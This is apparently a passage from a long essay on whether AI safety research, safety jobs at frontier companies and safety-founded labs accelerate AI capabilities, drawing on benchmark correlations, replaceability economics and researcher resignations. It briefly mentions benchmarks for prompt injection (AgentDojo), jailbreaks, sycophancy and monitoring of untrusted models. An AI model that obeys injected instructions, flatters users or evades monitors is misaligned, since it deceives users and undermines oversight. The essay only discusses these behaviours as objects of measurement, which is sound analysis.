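A test labeled as a safety test can also reward capability. BBQ tests for social bias, and one part of it asks questions whose answers are clear from the text. BBQ includes that part as a comparison, but *Safetywashing* points out that Google DeepMind and other developers have reported it as a safety result. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that models' rankings on BBQ accuracy resemble their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. A safety team assigned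 to raise BBQ accuracy could succeed by making the model better at reasoning.

### Process supervision and reasoning models

Process supervision rewards a model for each correct step of its reasoning, whereas outcome supervision rewards only the final answer. The safety argument for process supervision is that a model rewarded only for results may reach them in ways people would not endorse. Rewarding the steps encourages reasoning that people can follow and check.

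Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two methods on competition mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps and used them to train a reward model. They then had a language model write 1,860 solutions to each problem and used the reward model to pick the best. The chosen solution was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

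Lightman and colleagues intended this spillover. They reported that process supervision had a negative "alignment tax", the term for the performance developers give up to make a system safer, and they hoped that the better results would encourage other developers to adopt it. The direct effect and the spillover therefore both depended on adoption, as they do for the example grant.

The link to later reasoning models is weaker. OpenAI announced o1, its first such model, in September 2024 and credited its performance to large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's written reasoning. Lightman and several of his co-authors worked on o1, so their earlier research probably helped. But OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether the training rewarded individual steps, and the 2023 experiment had used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions. DeepSeek's description of R1 listed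 process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Process supervision evidently wasn't necessary for a strong reasoning model, though R1 doesn't show how much it helped OpenAI build one first.

### What the *Safetywashing* correlations measure

The broadest data on how safety relates to capability come from *Safetywashing*, in which Ren and colleagues tested 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models. They first gave each model a single capabilities score. To do this, they put its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks on a common scale and found the weighted combination along which the models differed most:

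capabilities score = w₁ × result₁ + w₂ × result₂ + … + w₁₂ × result₁₂

For chat models, this one number captured 70.8% of the variation in results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, with higher safety scores meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means identical rankings and −100% means opposite ones. Ordinary capability benchmarks have an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treat anything under 40% as low. The table gives some of their results for chat models.

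| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions, for oversight research | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally | 33.2% |
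| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's view | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of topic. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, adds a term for miscalibration to a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. Lower scores are better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that is always 99% confident and right 95% of the time is overconfident, but it gets a better score of 0.04² + 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05. In the language model results, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of miscalibration alone had a 20.1% correlation.

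None of these correlations shows that safety research causes capabilities progress. They compare models with one another, and the larger models were mostly trained with more computing power, which can raise both safety and capabilities scores. MT-Bench's correlation with training compute, for example, is 79.8%, about the same as its correlation with capabilities.

Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on capabilities and 50, 70 and 90 on an honesty test, so the two sets of scores have a correlation of 100%. If a new method adds 5 points to each honesty score and leaves capabilities unchanged, it has no capabilities spillover on these tests, but the correlation is still 100%. Conversely, a method for resisting jailbreaks could make models more capable even though the jailbreak test has a low correlation with capabilities.

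The correlations are more informative about a grant's direct effect. If larger models will do better on a safety test anyway, research that raises today's scores may only bring the improvement forward. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to work on problems that will persist or grow as models become more capable. So a grant to improve TruthfulQA scores could be a poor choice even if it did not accelerate capabilities.

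Later studies suggest caution about the smaller correlations. If each result used all 26 chat models, a rough 95% interval would be 57% to 90% for MT-Bench, which is clearly high, and about −66% to +2% for BBQ's ambiguous questions, where the estimate was −37.3%. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the models are related.

Wang and colleagues tested up to 22 models on agent safety and saw how unstable such results can be. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides which were unsafe. The share of harmless records that models correctly recognised correlated with MMLU scores at 0.85 for the first nine models, but at only 0.16 for 20. A measure that also rewarded catching unsafe records still correlated at 0.71. The benchmark's headline score had a different problem, since a model that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models with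 valid results.

Desai and colleagues compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests meant to measure the same safety concept often rank models quite differently. A statement such as "bias work is separate from capabilities" may therefore be true of one bias test but not another. Funders would do better to ask about the test an applicant plans to use.

### Measuring spillover

Citations are the easiest evidence to gather. *Zoology* (2023), a later paper on efficient language models, cites H3, a successor called Hyena, and the original induction-head research. But a citation may credit the source of a design or may be only a courtesy, so a reviewer has to read the papers and judge how much each owes to the one before. If induction-head research deserves a fifth of the credit for H3, and H3 deserves a fifth of the credit for a later design, the research deserves about 4% of the credit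 for that design by this route. Citations also miss anything that companies use without publishing.

Adoption in training is better evidence, especially if a company trains one model with the safety method and one without it. Suppose the method lets a model reach the same capabilities score with a fraction s less computing, and that the computing available for leading models grows by a factor of g each year. Then:

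acceleration in weeks ≈ 52 × ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln(g)

If a method saves 5% of computing and computing grows fourfold a year, the method speeds up progress by about 1.9 weeks, assuming every leading company adopts it and nobody else would have found it. The formula treats computing as the only limit on progress, so the true acceleration is probably smaller. Companies could run this comparison at small scale, although a saving on small models may not carry over to large ones.

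Researchers outside the companies can report both safety and capability scores, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, before and after applying a method to a fixed model. Unlike correlations across models, this isolates the method's effect. AgentDojo, which tests whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads, already scores both security and usefulness, but *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classifies 24 of 40 similar tests as measuring safety only. Ren and colleagues warn that such norms tend not to last. Early research on robustness to corrupted inputs proposed metrics that control for capability, but follow-up work moved away from them, so funders may need to require both scores.

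Even paired scores would not measure the commercial effect of a production monitor, because the monitor does not change the model's abilities. To estimate that effect, a company would have to record which releases it approved because of the monitor and how much later it would otherwise have approved them.

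## Whether safety researchers at AI companies are replaceable

A spillover may not count against the researcher who produced it, even if it can be measured precisely. Suppose a safety researcher joins a frontier AI company and her work makes AI arrive two days sooner. If the company would otherwise have hired someone whose work had the same effect, AI arrives on the same date whether she joins or not. A careers adviser could then ignore the acceleration and judge the job by its direct effect.

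In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. Many people want such jobs, so if she turned the job down, the charity would hire someone slightly less good who saved nine. She therefore saves only one extra life a week by taking it. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harmful work. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, she adds little or nothing to the world's carbon emissions, because another engineer would have done the work. She may even reduce them, since she cares about climate change and the other engineer probably doesn't.

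Sophie takes the petrochemical job so she can give the salary to charity. If she turned it down, the harm would still happen, but her replacement would keep the money. A safety researcher's case is less clear, because the same work both speeds up AI development and improves safety, and a replacement might do both.

### The chain of displaced workers

MacAskill compares Sophie only with the person who would have taken her job, and mentions in a footnote that real cases can be considerably more complex. One complication is that the other candidate has to work somewhere else. 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect*, an early article on jobs in harmful industries, points out that this candidate displaces someone from another job, who then displaces someone else, and so on. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the "Iteration Effect" and argues that the analysis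 has to cover every step.

Suppose a newcomer would do 10 units of good on a company's safety team. The runner-up would do 9 units there or 8 at a nonprofit, and a third researcher would do 7 at the nonprofit. Suppose also that a job at the company causes 4 units of harm through acceleration, whoever holds it, and a job at the nonprofit causes 1.

| What happens | Good | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| The newcomer stays out of the field | 9 + 7 = 16 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
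| She joins the company; the nonprofit has one post | 10 + 8 = 18 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| She joins the company; the nonprofit hires both others | 10 + 8 + 7 = 25 | 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 |
| The company adds a post for her | 10 + 9 + 7 = 26 | 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 |

Compared with the runner-up alone, the newcomer appears to add 1 unit of good and no harm. Over the whole chain, she adds 2 units of good and no harm if the nonprofit has one post, and 9 units of good and 1 of harm if it has room for both. She can mostly ignore the acceleration in these cases, because it depends mainly on how many people the company employs. If the company adds a post for her, she displaces nobody and adds 10 units of good and 4 of harm.

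These figures assume that the newcomer would otherwise have done nothing for safety. If she would have done 8 units of good at a government institute that couldn't replace her, the gain falls from 9 to 1.

### How many jobs one more person adds

How often an extra applicant leads to an extra job depends on supply and demand. Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan (2014) analysed this for 80,000 Hours in *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* One more person willing to work in an industry pushes wages down very slightly. In response, employers create some jobs and some other workers leave for another industry.

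The result depends on two elasticities. Let η be the percentage by which employers increase hiring when wages fall by 1%, and ε the percentage by which the number of willing workers falls. If the newcomer lowers wages enough for employers to create ηx jobs, then εx other workers leave. The new jobs must equal the newcomer minus the leavers, so ηx = 1 − εx, which gives x = 1/(η + ε) and:

net jobs added = η / (η + ε)

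With η = 1 and ε = 0.5, each newcomer adds about 0.67 jobs, so three newcomers would add two jobs and push one other person out of the industry. If the elasticities are equal, each newcomer adds half a job. If the number of posts is fixed, as it roughly is for medical training places in Britain, η is zero and a newcomer adds no jobs. Some employers, though, have such specific requirements that they hire nearly everyone who meets them, and O'Keeffe-O'Donovan thinks that taking a job with one of these employers adds close to one job.

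Nobody seems to have measured these elasticities for AI safety researchers, and estimates for better-studied occupations vary widely. One study that he cites put the elasticity of nurses' supply to a single hospital between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one lowered the estimate to 0.1. With η at 1, those estimates imply between 0.21 and 0.91 of a job.

For AI companies, the upper part of the range looks more likely. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) takes the companies' high salaries and fast hiring as signs that talent is a substantial bottleneck, and says safety roles can be very hard to fill. People who work on AI safety also tend to care a lot about it, so few would leave the field over slightly lower pay, which keeps ε low. A safety team with a fixed number of approved posts is an exception, at least until the next budget.

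The formula also treats workers as interchangeable. A company usually offers the job to the candidate it thinks best, so the person who gets the offer should expect to get more done than the runner-up would. 80,000 Hours points out that this is bad if the work is harmful. A safety researcher who is unusually good at making models follow instructions may add more to both safety and the product than the runner-up would.

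Researchers' motives matter mostly where the job leaves room for choice. A researcher who worries about catastrophe might keep a commercially useful result within a small group, or blow the whistle when a less worried colleague would keep quiet. But that room can be small. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing roles to try out for other roles instead.

### Discounting the benefit and the harm

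80,000 Hours at first gave replaceability more weight than it does now. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it apologised for having sometimes presented a misleadingly simple version of the argument, including as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. People were using the argument both to excuse harmful jobs and to dismiss useful ones. But "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm", so your true impact can still be large even if it is smaller than it looks.

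The argument can't turn a harmful job into a good one if it is applied equally to the job's benefit and harm. If a fraction k of both the benefit B and the harm H would not have happened without the employee, her net effect is k × (B − H), which has the same sign as B − H. The sign can change only if a replacement would supply a larger share of one than of the other. The table uses a job with 10 units of benefit and 12 of harm as an example.

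| Benefit that would happen anyway | Harm that would happen anyway | Employee's net effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| 50% | 50% | 5 − 6 = −1 |
| 30% | 80% | 7 − 2.4 = +4.6 |
| 80% | 30% | 2 − 8.4 = −6.4 |

The harm is more replaceable than the safety benefit when the company badly wants the commercial by-product and cares much less about the safety result. If the safety researcher turned the job down, the company might hire a good engineer who made the model equally reliable for customers but never asked whether the method would work on a more dangerous system. Christiano's defence of early RLHF work is similar, since he thinks others would soon have developed the profitable part.

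A researcher's safety work can also be easier to replace than her contribution to capabilities. A well-known safety team may have dozens of capable, worried applicants, so its research would go ahead without any particular one of them. But if the person it hires has rare experience of training very large models, and the company borrows her for that, she speeds up capabilities in a way that another hire wouldn't. Similarly, a researcher with a strong reputation may make the company look more trustworthy than her replacement would. An adviser who discounts only the acceleration is assuming that it would happen without the applicant and that the safety work wouldn't, and needs to know enough about the team and the applicant to justify that.

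### When AI systems do the research

O'Keeffe-O'Donovan expected η to be fairly low in knowledge-based industries because employers there can't easily replace people. AI systems that do research undermine that assumption. A company that can choose between hiring people and running more AI researchers will adjust its hiring a lot when wages change a little. Raising η from 1 to 4, with ε at 0.5, raises the number of jobs a newcomer adds from 0.67 to 0.89. But the company would partly pay for the extra person by running fewer AI researchers, so the amount of research might rise by much less than one would expect from the number of jobs added.

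Companies can also cope more easily when people leave. A company might need only more computing power to replace a worried engineer, so resigning would do less to slow it down. Capabilities research may be easier to automate than safety research, because a computer can often score whether a model has become more capable, while judging whether it has become safer still takes people who know what to look for. If so, any work a safety researcher does that advances capabilities will become replaceable sooner than the work that improves safety.

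In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky suggested that even a few months with AI systems at roughly human level could yield "millions of person-years" of work, some of it on alignment. One employee's own research would then do little good or harm. It could still matter whether anyone inside the company argued for spending that labour on safety and checked the results.

### People who stay or join

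Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has a large financial stake in the company. He told Wiblin to imagine that everyone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous, and wishes the world would develop it much more slowly, kept away from AI companies and capabilities research. He expected progress to slow only slightly, because the remaining developers would take the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome the slowdown in itself but thinks the overall result would be bad.

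In his forecast, Karnofsky treats capabilities work as mostly replaceable and safety work as mostly irreplaceable. That is reasonable if the people who remain don't believe in the risk, since they would have little reason to rebuild the safety teams. The forecast is a better argument for staying on a safety team than for staying in a capabilities role, where the employee mainly contributes work that Karnofsky expects others to take over.

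Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he separates the employer's effect from the employee's. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He doesn't think that question settles whether someone should work there. If a company adds 100 units of risk and one employee's work removes 1, the total is 99 with her and 100 without her. He knows people at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful, and thinks some of them are right to be there.

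The separation works less well when an employee's effect comes from making the company more successful. Carlsmith recognises several such effects. His move could signal more trust in Anthropic than he has. It also adds to a concentration of safety researchers there, which he considers a real problem but accepts. He also worries that colleagues, equity or informal pressure could change what he believes or says. He agreed with Anthropic in advance that he could write freely about AI, except about his own work there, and would treat losing that freedom in practice as a strong reason to leave.

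In September 2026, 80,000 Hours still summed up its advice as "it's complicated", though it had last substantially updated that advice in August 2024, well before the incidents and resignations of 2026. It recommends considering roles in alignment, information security and safety policy. It generally advises against jobs that mainly make the company more successful, such as sales, fundraising and research on more powerful models, unless people trust the company's leadership enough to feel "awesome" about it. It doesn't accept replaceability as an excuse for harmful work, and it considers replaceability usually too hard to model to be an important factor.

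Before writing this advice, the organisation asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI should take roles that advance capabilities, and published the 11 replies in *Anonymous advice*. One contributor thought commercial incentives for capabilities work far exceeded anything the organisation's readers could add. Another warned of people who join a company to learn, make friends among its researchers, and end up dismissing the risks without hearing an argument that would have persuaded them at the start. A safety researcher who changes in this way loses much of the advantage she was supposed to have over whoever the company would otherwise have hired.

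### People who leave or refuse

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says its author always answers "No" when engineers ask whether to join a frontier AI company, because the companies' main output is research that hastens superhuman AI.

Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, extends the objection to safety teams. He argues that safety researchers can't keep up as other engineers make models more complex, and that the researchers' techniques help turn those models into products. He adds that managers under competitive pressure can order safety researchers to do commercial work, and that having these researchers on staff helps the company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and reassure customers.

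Derek Shiller asked in reply whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety, or if the companies hired less capable or less worried people to do it. Ellen said he would prefer that the companies leave nearly ceremonial safety roles empty and admit openly that they are scaling up recklessly, though he didn't expect this to happen. If a company will fill the role anyway, one person's refusal doesn't deprive it of a safety team to advertise, so Ellen's argument is stronger as advice to a whole community than to a single applicant.

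Shiller also thought that even a ceremonial role could be worth taking. Capabilities researchers might take the danger more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone who was worried about it, and only employees can blow the whistle on reckless behaviour from inside. Ellen saw whistleblowing as the crux, and had some hope that safety researchers' presence would be good overall if some of them actually did it.

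Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety, and that governments are unlikely to restrain AI development while the public can't see what happens inside the companies. Replaceability could favour a move like his even if the two jobs were equally valuable. A company with a famous safety team and very high salaries can probably fill a vacancy more easily than a nonprofit can find an evaluator who has worked inside a frontier company.

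Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in early September, researched how to train AI models, not how to make them safe. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* adds that he doesn't believe Anthropic is currently cutting corners on safety. He fears that competition could eventually push even a careful company to take greater risks.

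Anthropic can presumably hire another training researcher, so most of the effect of Coxon's resignation probably came from the publicity. His announcement had more than 115 million views within days. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested, which makes it hard to dismiss the warning as self-interested. But people can sometimes speak out without leaving, as Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, and Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, did when they publicly supported parts of what Coxon had said. Nolan treats their support as the new element in an otherwise familiar kind of resignation.

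In October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argues that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because those efforts sometimes conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He says he isn't judging employees who stay, and grants that they have real reasons, above all access to far more information and resources than the public has. He also admits that motivated reasoning kept him from facing the dangers of his own research for years.

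Bengio has an interest too, since he is recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. His advice is more practical with that money than it would have been a few years earlier, because a researcher who leaves has somewhere else to do expensive work. Whether her move helps still depends on who takes over her old job and whom she displaces at the new one.

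### Many people reasoning alike

If every worried employee stays because someone else would take the job, the companies keep a large group of skilled people who would all prefer a slower race. 80,000 Hours' *Collective Action* (2012) considers a version of this problem in which graduates enter a harmful industry to earn money for charity. Each correctly reasons that joining does more good than harm, yet all agree the outcome is not ideal. The article replies that graduates decide at different times, so later ones can see how many have already joined. As the easy ways of improving the industry run out, joining becomes less attractive, until graduates stop joining.

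This works only if people notice when enough have joined. Carlsmith knew that Anthropic already employed a large share of the field's talent, and took a job there because he thought it suited him unusually well. He may well be right, but many applicants could say something similar.

A group can also be much harder to replace than its members are one at a time. Suppose 500 worried people work on capabilities at one company, and if any one of them left, the company could replace 90% of that person's work. Each concludes that leaving would remove only a tenth of a person's work, which would add up to 50 people's work across the group. But if all 500 left together, the company might run short of good candidates and replace only 60%. It would then lose 200 people's work, or 0.4 per person, four times what each had calculated.

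Karnofsky accepts the moral idea behind this objection. He told Wiblin that for something like littering, people should ask what would happen if everyone who thinks like them acted the same way. He thinks AI development is different, because many developers don't believe in the risk or don't mind taking it, and wouldn't slow down even if others did. His own decision to leave the race would have little or no correlation with theirs. He expects that if Anthropic pulled out, its competitors would be delighted and would find recruiting easier.

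This answer works well for competitors who want to race, but less well for other worried employees, whose choices probably do resemble his. Benton reports that many safety researchers he knows feel trapped by the same thought, that if their companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place. Karnofsky's thought experiment about everyone leaving at once covers this group directly, so his disagreement with Bengio is partly about how large an effect leaving together would have.

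More recent evidence suggests that it could be larger than Karnofsky expected in 2025. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Marks, speaking for himself, said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Senior people are harder to replace, so losing many of them could slow a company considerably. However, signing a letter is much easier than resigning, and the signatories asked for a way to slow the whole field, which doesn't mean they would leave it to their competitors.

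### Complicity in harm that would happen anyway

Some people would refuse a harmful job even if they were certain a replacement would do the same harm. As 80,000 Hours observes, if a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim first. On this view, taking part in a wrong is objectionable in itself, whether or not the person is replaceable.

MacAskill answers with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which Jim can save 19 people by killing one person who would die anyway. Williams was a prominent critic of utilitarianism, but he thought Jim should probably do it. Jim's act would leave nobody worse off and 19 people better off, whereas shooting the hitman's victim first helps no one. MacAskill suggests asking what the potential victims would want if they were well informed. The nurse in the earlier example would want the safety researcher to take the job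 if the researcher would make AI safer than a replacement would, without speeding up its development any more.

The researcher often can't promise that, because being better at the job may cause more acceleration. MacAskill thinks it can still be right to cause some extra harm as an unintended side effect, but only for a considerably greater good. He wouldn't accept the foreseen deaths of 100 civilians to save 101 others. An evaluator who agrees would want a safety job to add clearly more good than harm, so adding 10 units of good and 4 of harm might be acceptable, while adding 10 and 9 would not.

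Williams also imagined George, who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job at a factory that makes them. If he refuses, someone keener will take the job and make more weapons. MacAskill grants that George's integrity gives him a strong reason to refuse, but argues that such reasons disappear when the objection rests on a mistake about what the job would do. A capabilities researcher who believes that nobody should be building more powerful AI is in much the same position as George.

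A safety researcher is closer to MacAskill's example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis so that he could save 1,200 Jews. But Schindler deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than a replacement would have, while a successful alignment method usually makes the company's product better.

MacAskill defends only careers he calls morally controversial, such as work for petrochemical or arms companies, and excludes reprehensible ones such as contract killing. Whether work at a frontier AI company is controversial or reprehensible depends partly on how dangerous one thinks the company is. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, a far higher risk than anyone would tolerate from an ordinary employer. 80,000 Hours sees a strong common-sense case against doing work one believes is harmful overall, even if someone else would do it.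 That advice concerns the employee's own work, so Hubinger could follow it and stay in his job, provided he has good reason to think that his research reduces the risk by more than it adds to it by speeding up the race.

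## Whether companies founded for safety speed up the race

A safety researcher can argue that a frontier AI company will exist whether or not she joins it, but its founders and first funders can't argue this as easily. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who worried that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and all three now compete to build it. If founding these companies intensified the race, the harm belongs in the term r, which most of the earlier examples set to zero.

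### Three foundings

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The following year, Legg told an interviewer that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. Hassabis later discussed the danger with Elon Musk. Musk said that a colony on Mars would give people a refuge if AI turned on them, and Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them there. Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* treats this conversation as part of the origin of OpenAI.

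Musk, Sam Altman and others started OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Its mission was to build safe AI and spread the benefits widely, and at first it strongly emphasized distributing the technology itself.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after a dispute with its leadership and started the company in 2021. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), they write that they expected AI to matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions and weren't confident that it would go well. They also write that, at OpenAI, members of the team worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power, and led the training of GPT-3. In a footnote, they say this work had a safety motive, because they wanted models that could read and write so that they could experiment with AI that engages with human values.

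Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since described his doubts about working on AI at all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says part of his answer was that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it.

OpenAI was partly a response to DeepMind, and Anthropic was a response to OpenAI. In both cases the founders may have been right that they would be more careful than the company they were worried about. But each time people reason this way, they add a competitor without removing the older one.

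### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the main philanthropic funder of AI safety work, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to one such company, OpenAI (Open Philanthropy 2017). Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy thought general support would probably do some good by itself, but the case for the grant depended on the partnership. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research and for analysis of future policy problems.

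The funder also said the grant was much larger than its others in the field because work on AI risk would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. In that case, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. This is a good reason to want a seat on OpenAI's board, but also a reason to worry about funding it, because speeding up OpenAI does more damage if it is that important.

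The published reasoning contains no estimate of acceleration. Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory, and how well the two organisations' views matched. Its test for renewal, whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force, was broad enough to include acceleration but didn't mention it. The page discloses that Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

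Hoffman objected soon afterwards that a laboratory with a comfortable lead can stop to check its work, but one with a close rival is tempted to skip steps. He added that each team trusts itself more than the other, so when one sees the other hurrying, it has what looks like a safety reason to hurry too. Hoffman thought the grant would do harm even if OpenAI's research turned out to be irrelevant to superintelligence, because it would draw attention away from groups that worked on the problem directly.

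Some of his readers thought he exaggerated OpenAI's role. Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu had large AI groups before OpenAI existed, so no single company had ever been far enough ahead to take its time. One reader thought that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had done far more to start a race in Asia. That may well be true, but AlphaGo came from DeepMind, which also had safety-minded founders, so it is a better defence of OpenAI than of such founders in general.

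The grant was large by OpenAI's standards at the time. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies a total of roughly $32 million. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of that. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, still thinks the money made little difference to OpenAI's survival. He expects OpenAI would otherwise have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm sooner, or its other donors would have given more. If so, the grant might even have slightly delayed OpenAI's commercialization.

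A participant in the same discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, compared research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. Thirty extra draws give a laboratory with no other money a 26% chance of producing one (1 − 0.99³⁰). If the laboratory can already afford 1,000 draws, thirty more raise its chance by about a thousandth of a percentage point. OpenAI's founders had talked of up to $1 billion in donations, so the effect depends on how much of that money it could have used. The reply was that investors don't wait for an impressive model, because they will pay for a good story and smaller milestones.

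Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He accepted that faster progress is bad, all else equal, but thought OpenAI had set some useful precedents and was probably more concerned about the risks than whichever company would have replaced it. He called the question highly debatable. He also thought the grant should be judged separately from OpenAI, because much of the reason for making it was to take part in early decisions.

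By that standard, a lot depends on what the board seat achieved. Moskovitz says that Karnofsky made room for safety concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but that a director's counterfactual influence is hard to establish. Karnofsky left the board in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped found Anthropic. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, then reinstated him within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. Critics conclude that $30 million bought very little control. One defender answers that many observers at the time thought Altman might stay out, so the failure wasn't obvious in advance. This seems a fair defence of the original decision, but it doesn't show that the benefits arrived.

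### Why Anthropic says it must be at the frontier

Anthropic's central argument in 2023 was that safety research needs the most capable models. It worried most about systems close to human level, and doubted that anyone could make much progress on the problems they pose without access to them. Some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also have to learn how a method's effects change as models grow, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, the convincing evidence will have to come from large models. Anthropic thought renting access from another company wouldn't be enough, because interpretability research and training experiments need the model itself.

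Anthropic acknowledged that safety-motivated research could hasten the deployment of dangerous technology, and wrote that it must make every effort to prevent this. But it also wrote that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated systems. It said it generally didn't publish capabilities research. It had also held back the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, and used it for safety research until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

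In his interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, described three ways a frontier company can reduce risk. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy. It can compete on responsibility, so that careless companies have trouble recruiting and have to improve. And it can use its access to powerful models to find out how dangerous they are and tell everyone else.

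Karnofsky's model for the first route is the campaign for cage-free eggs, which Open Philanthropy funded. Advocates found that a handful of protesters could get a company to make a pledge that would have taken years to win from a legislature, and companies kept perhaps half or more of these pledges. He says this only works for measures that cost companies little, and that the aim is to improve the situation, not to fix it completely. But the advocates won the pledges without running a food company themselves. Outside pressure might spread cheap safety measures among AI companies too, so the case for founding a competitor depends on measures that nobody could have invented or tested from outside.

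### How much safety research has needed frontier models

Anthropic's claim about research is partly testable. In 2026 one analyst collected 521 AI safety papers and blog posts published between 2019 and 2025, and had a language model score how much each one's main result depended on advanced AI. A score of 1 means the work, such as a mathematical proof, needed no AI model, and 2 means smaller or older models were enough. A 3 means stronger models clearly improved the work, but the main finding held without them. Only a 4 means the result required a frontier model. The language model scored 477 of the contributions and had too little evidence to score the other 44.

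| Dependence on advanced models | All 477 scored works | 96 most cited per year |
|---|---|---|
| None, or non-frontier models sufficient (1–2) | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Capability-assisted (3) | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| Frontier-dependent (4) | 2.7% | 7.3% |

On this evidence, safety research has rarely needed frontier models, although better models have often helped. The most cited work depends more on advanced models, but the 7.3% figure represents only seven of 96 papers, with a rough 95% interval of 4% to 14%. The classifier's scores are also approximate. They matched the analyst's hand ratings on five of ten works and were one level off on the other five. None of those disagreements involved a 4, and only 5% of a sample scored a 4 even under instructions written to favour Anthropic's view.

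The results differ a lot by field. In research on controlling and monitoring untrusted models, 8.9% of works needed frontier models, the highest share of any field. In interpretability, which Anthropic gives as one reason it needs its own models, 86.5% of works scored 1 or 2.

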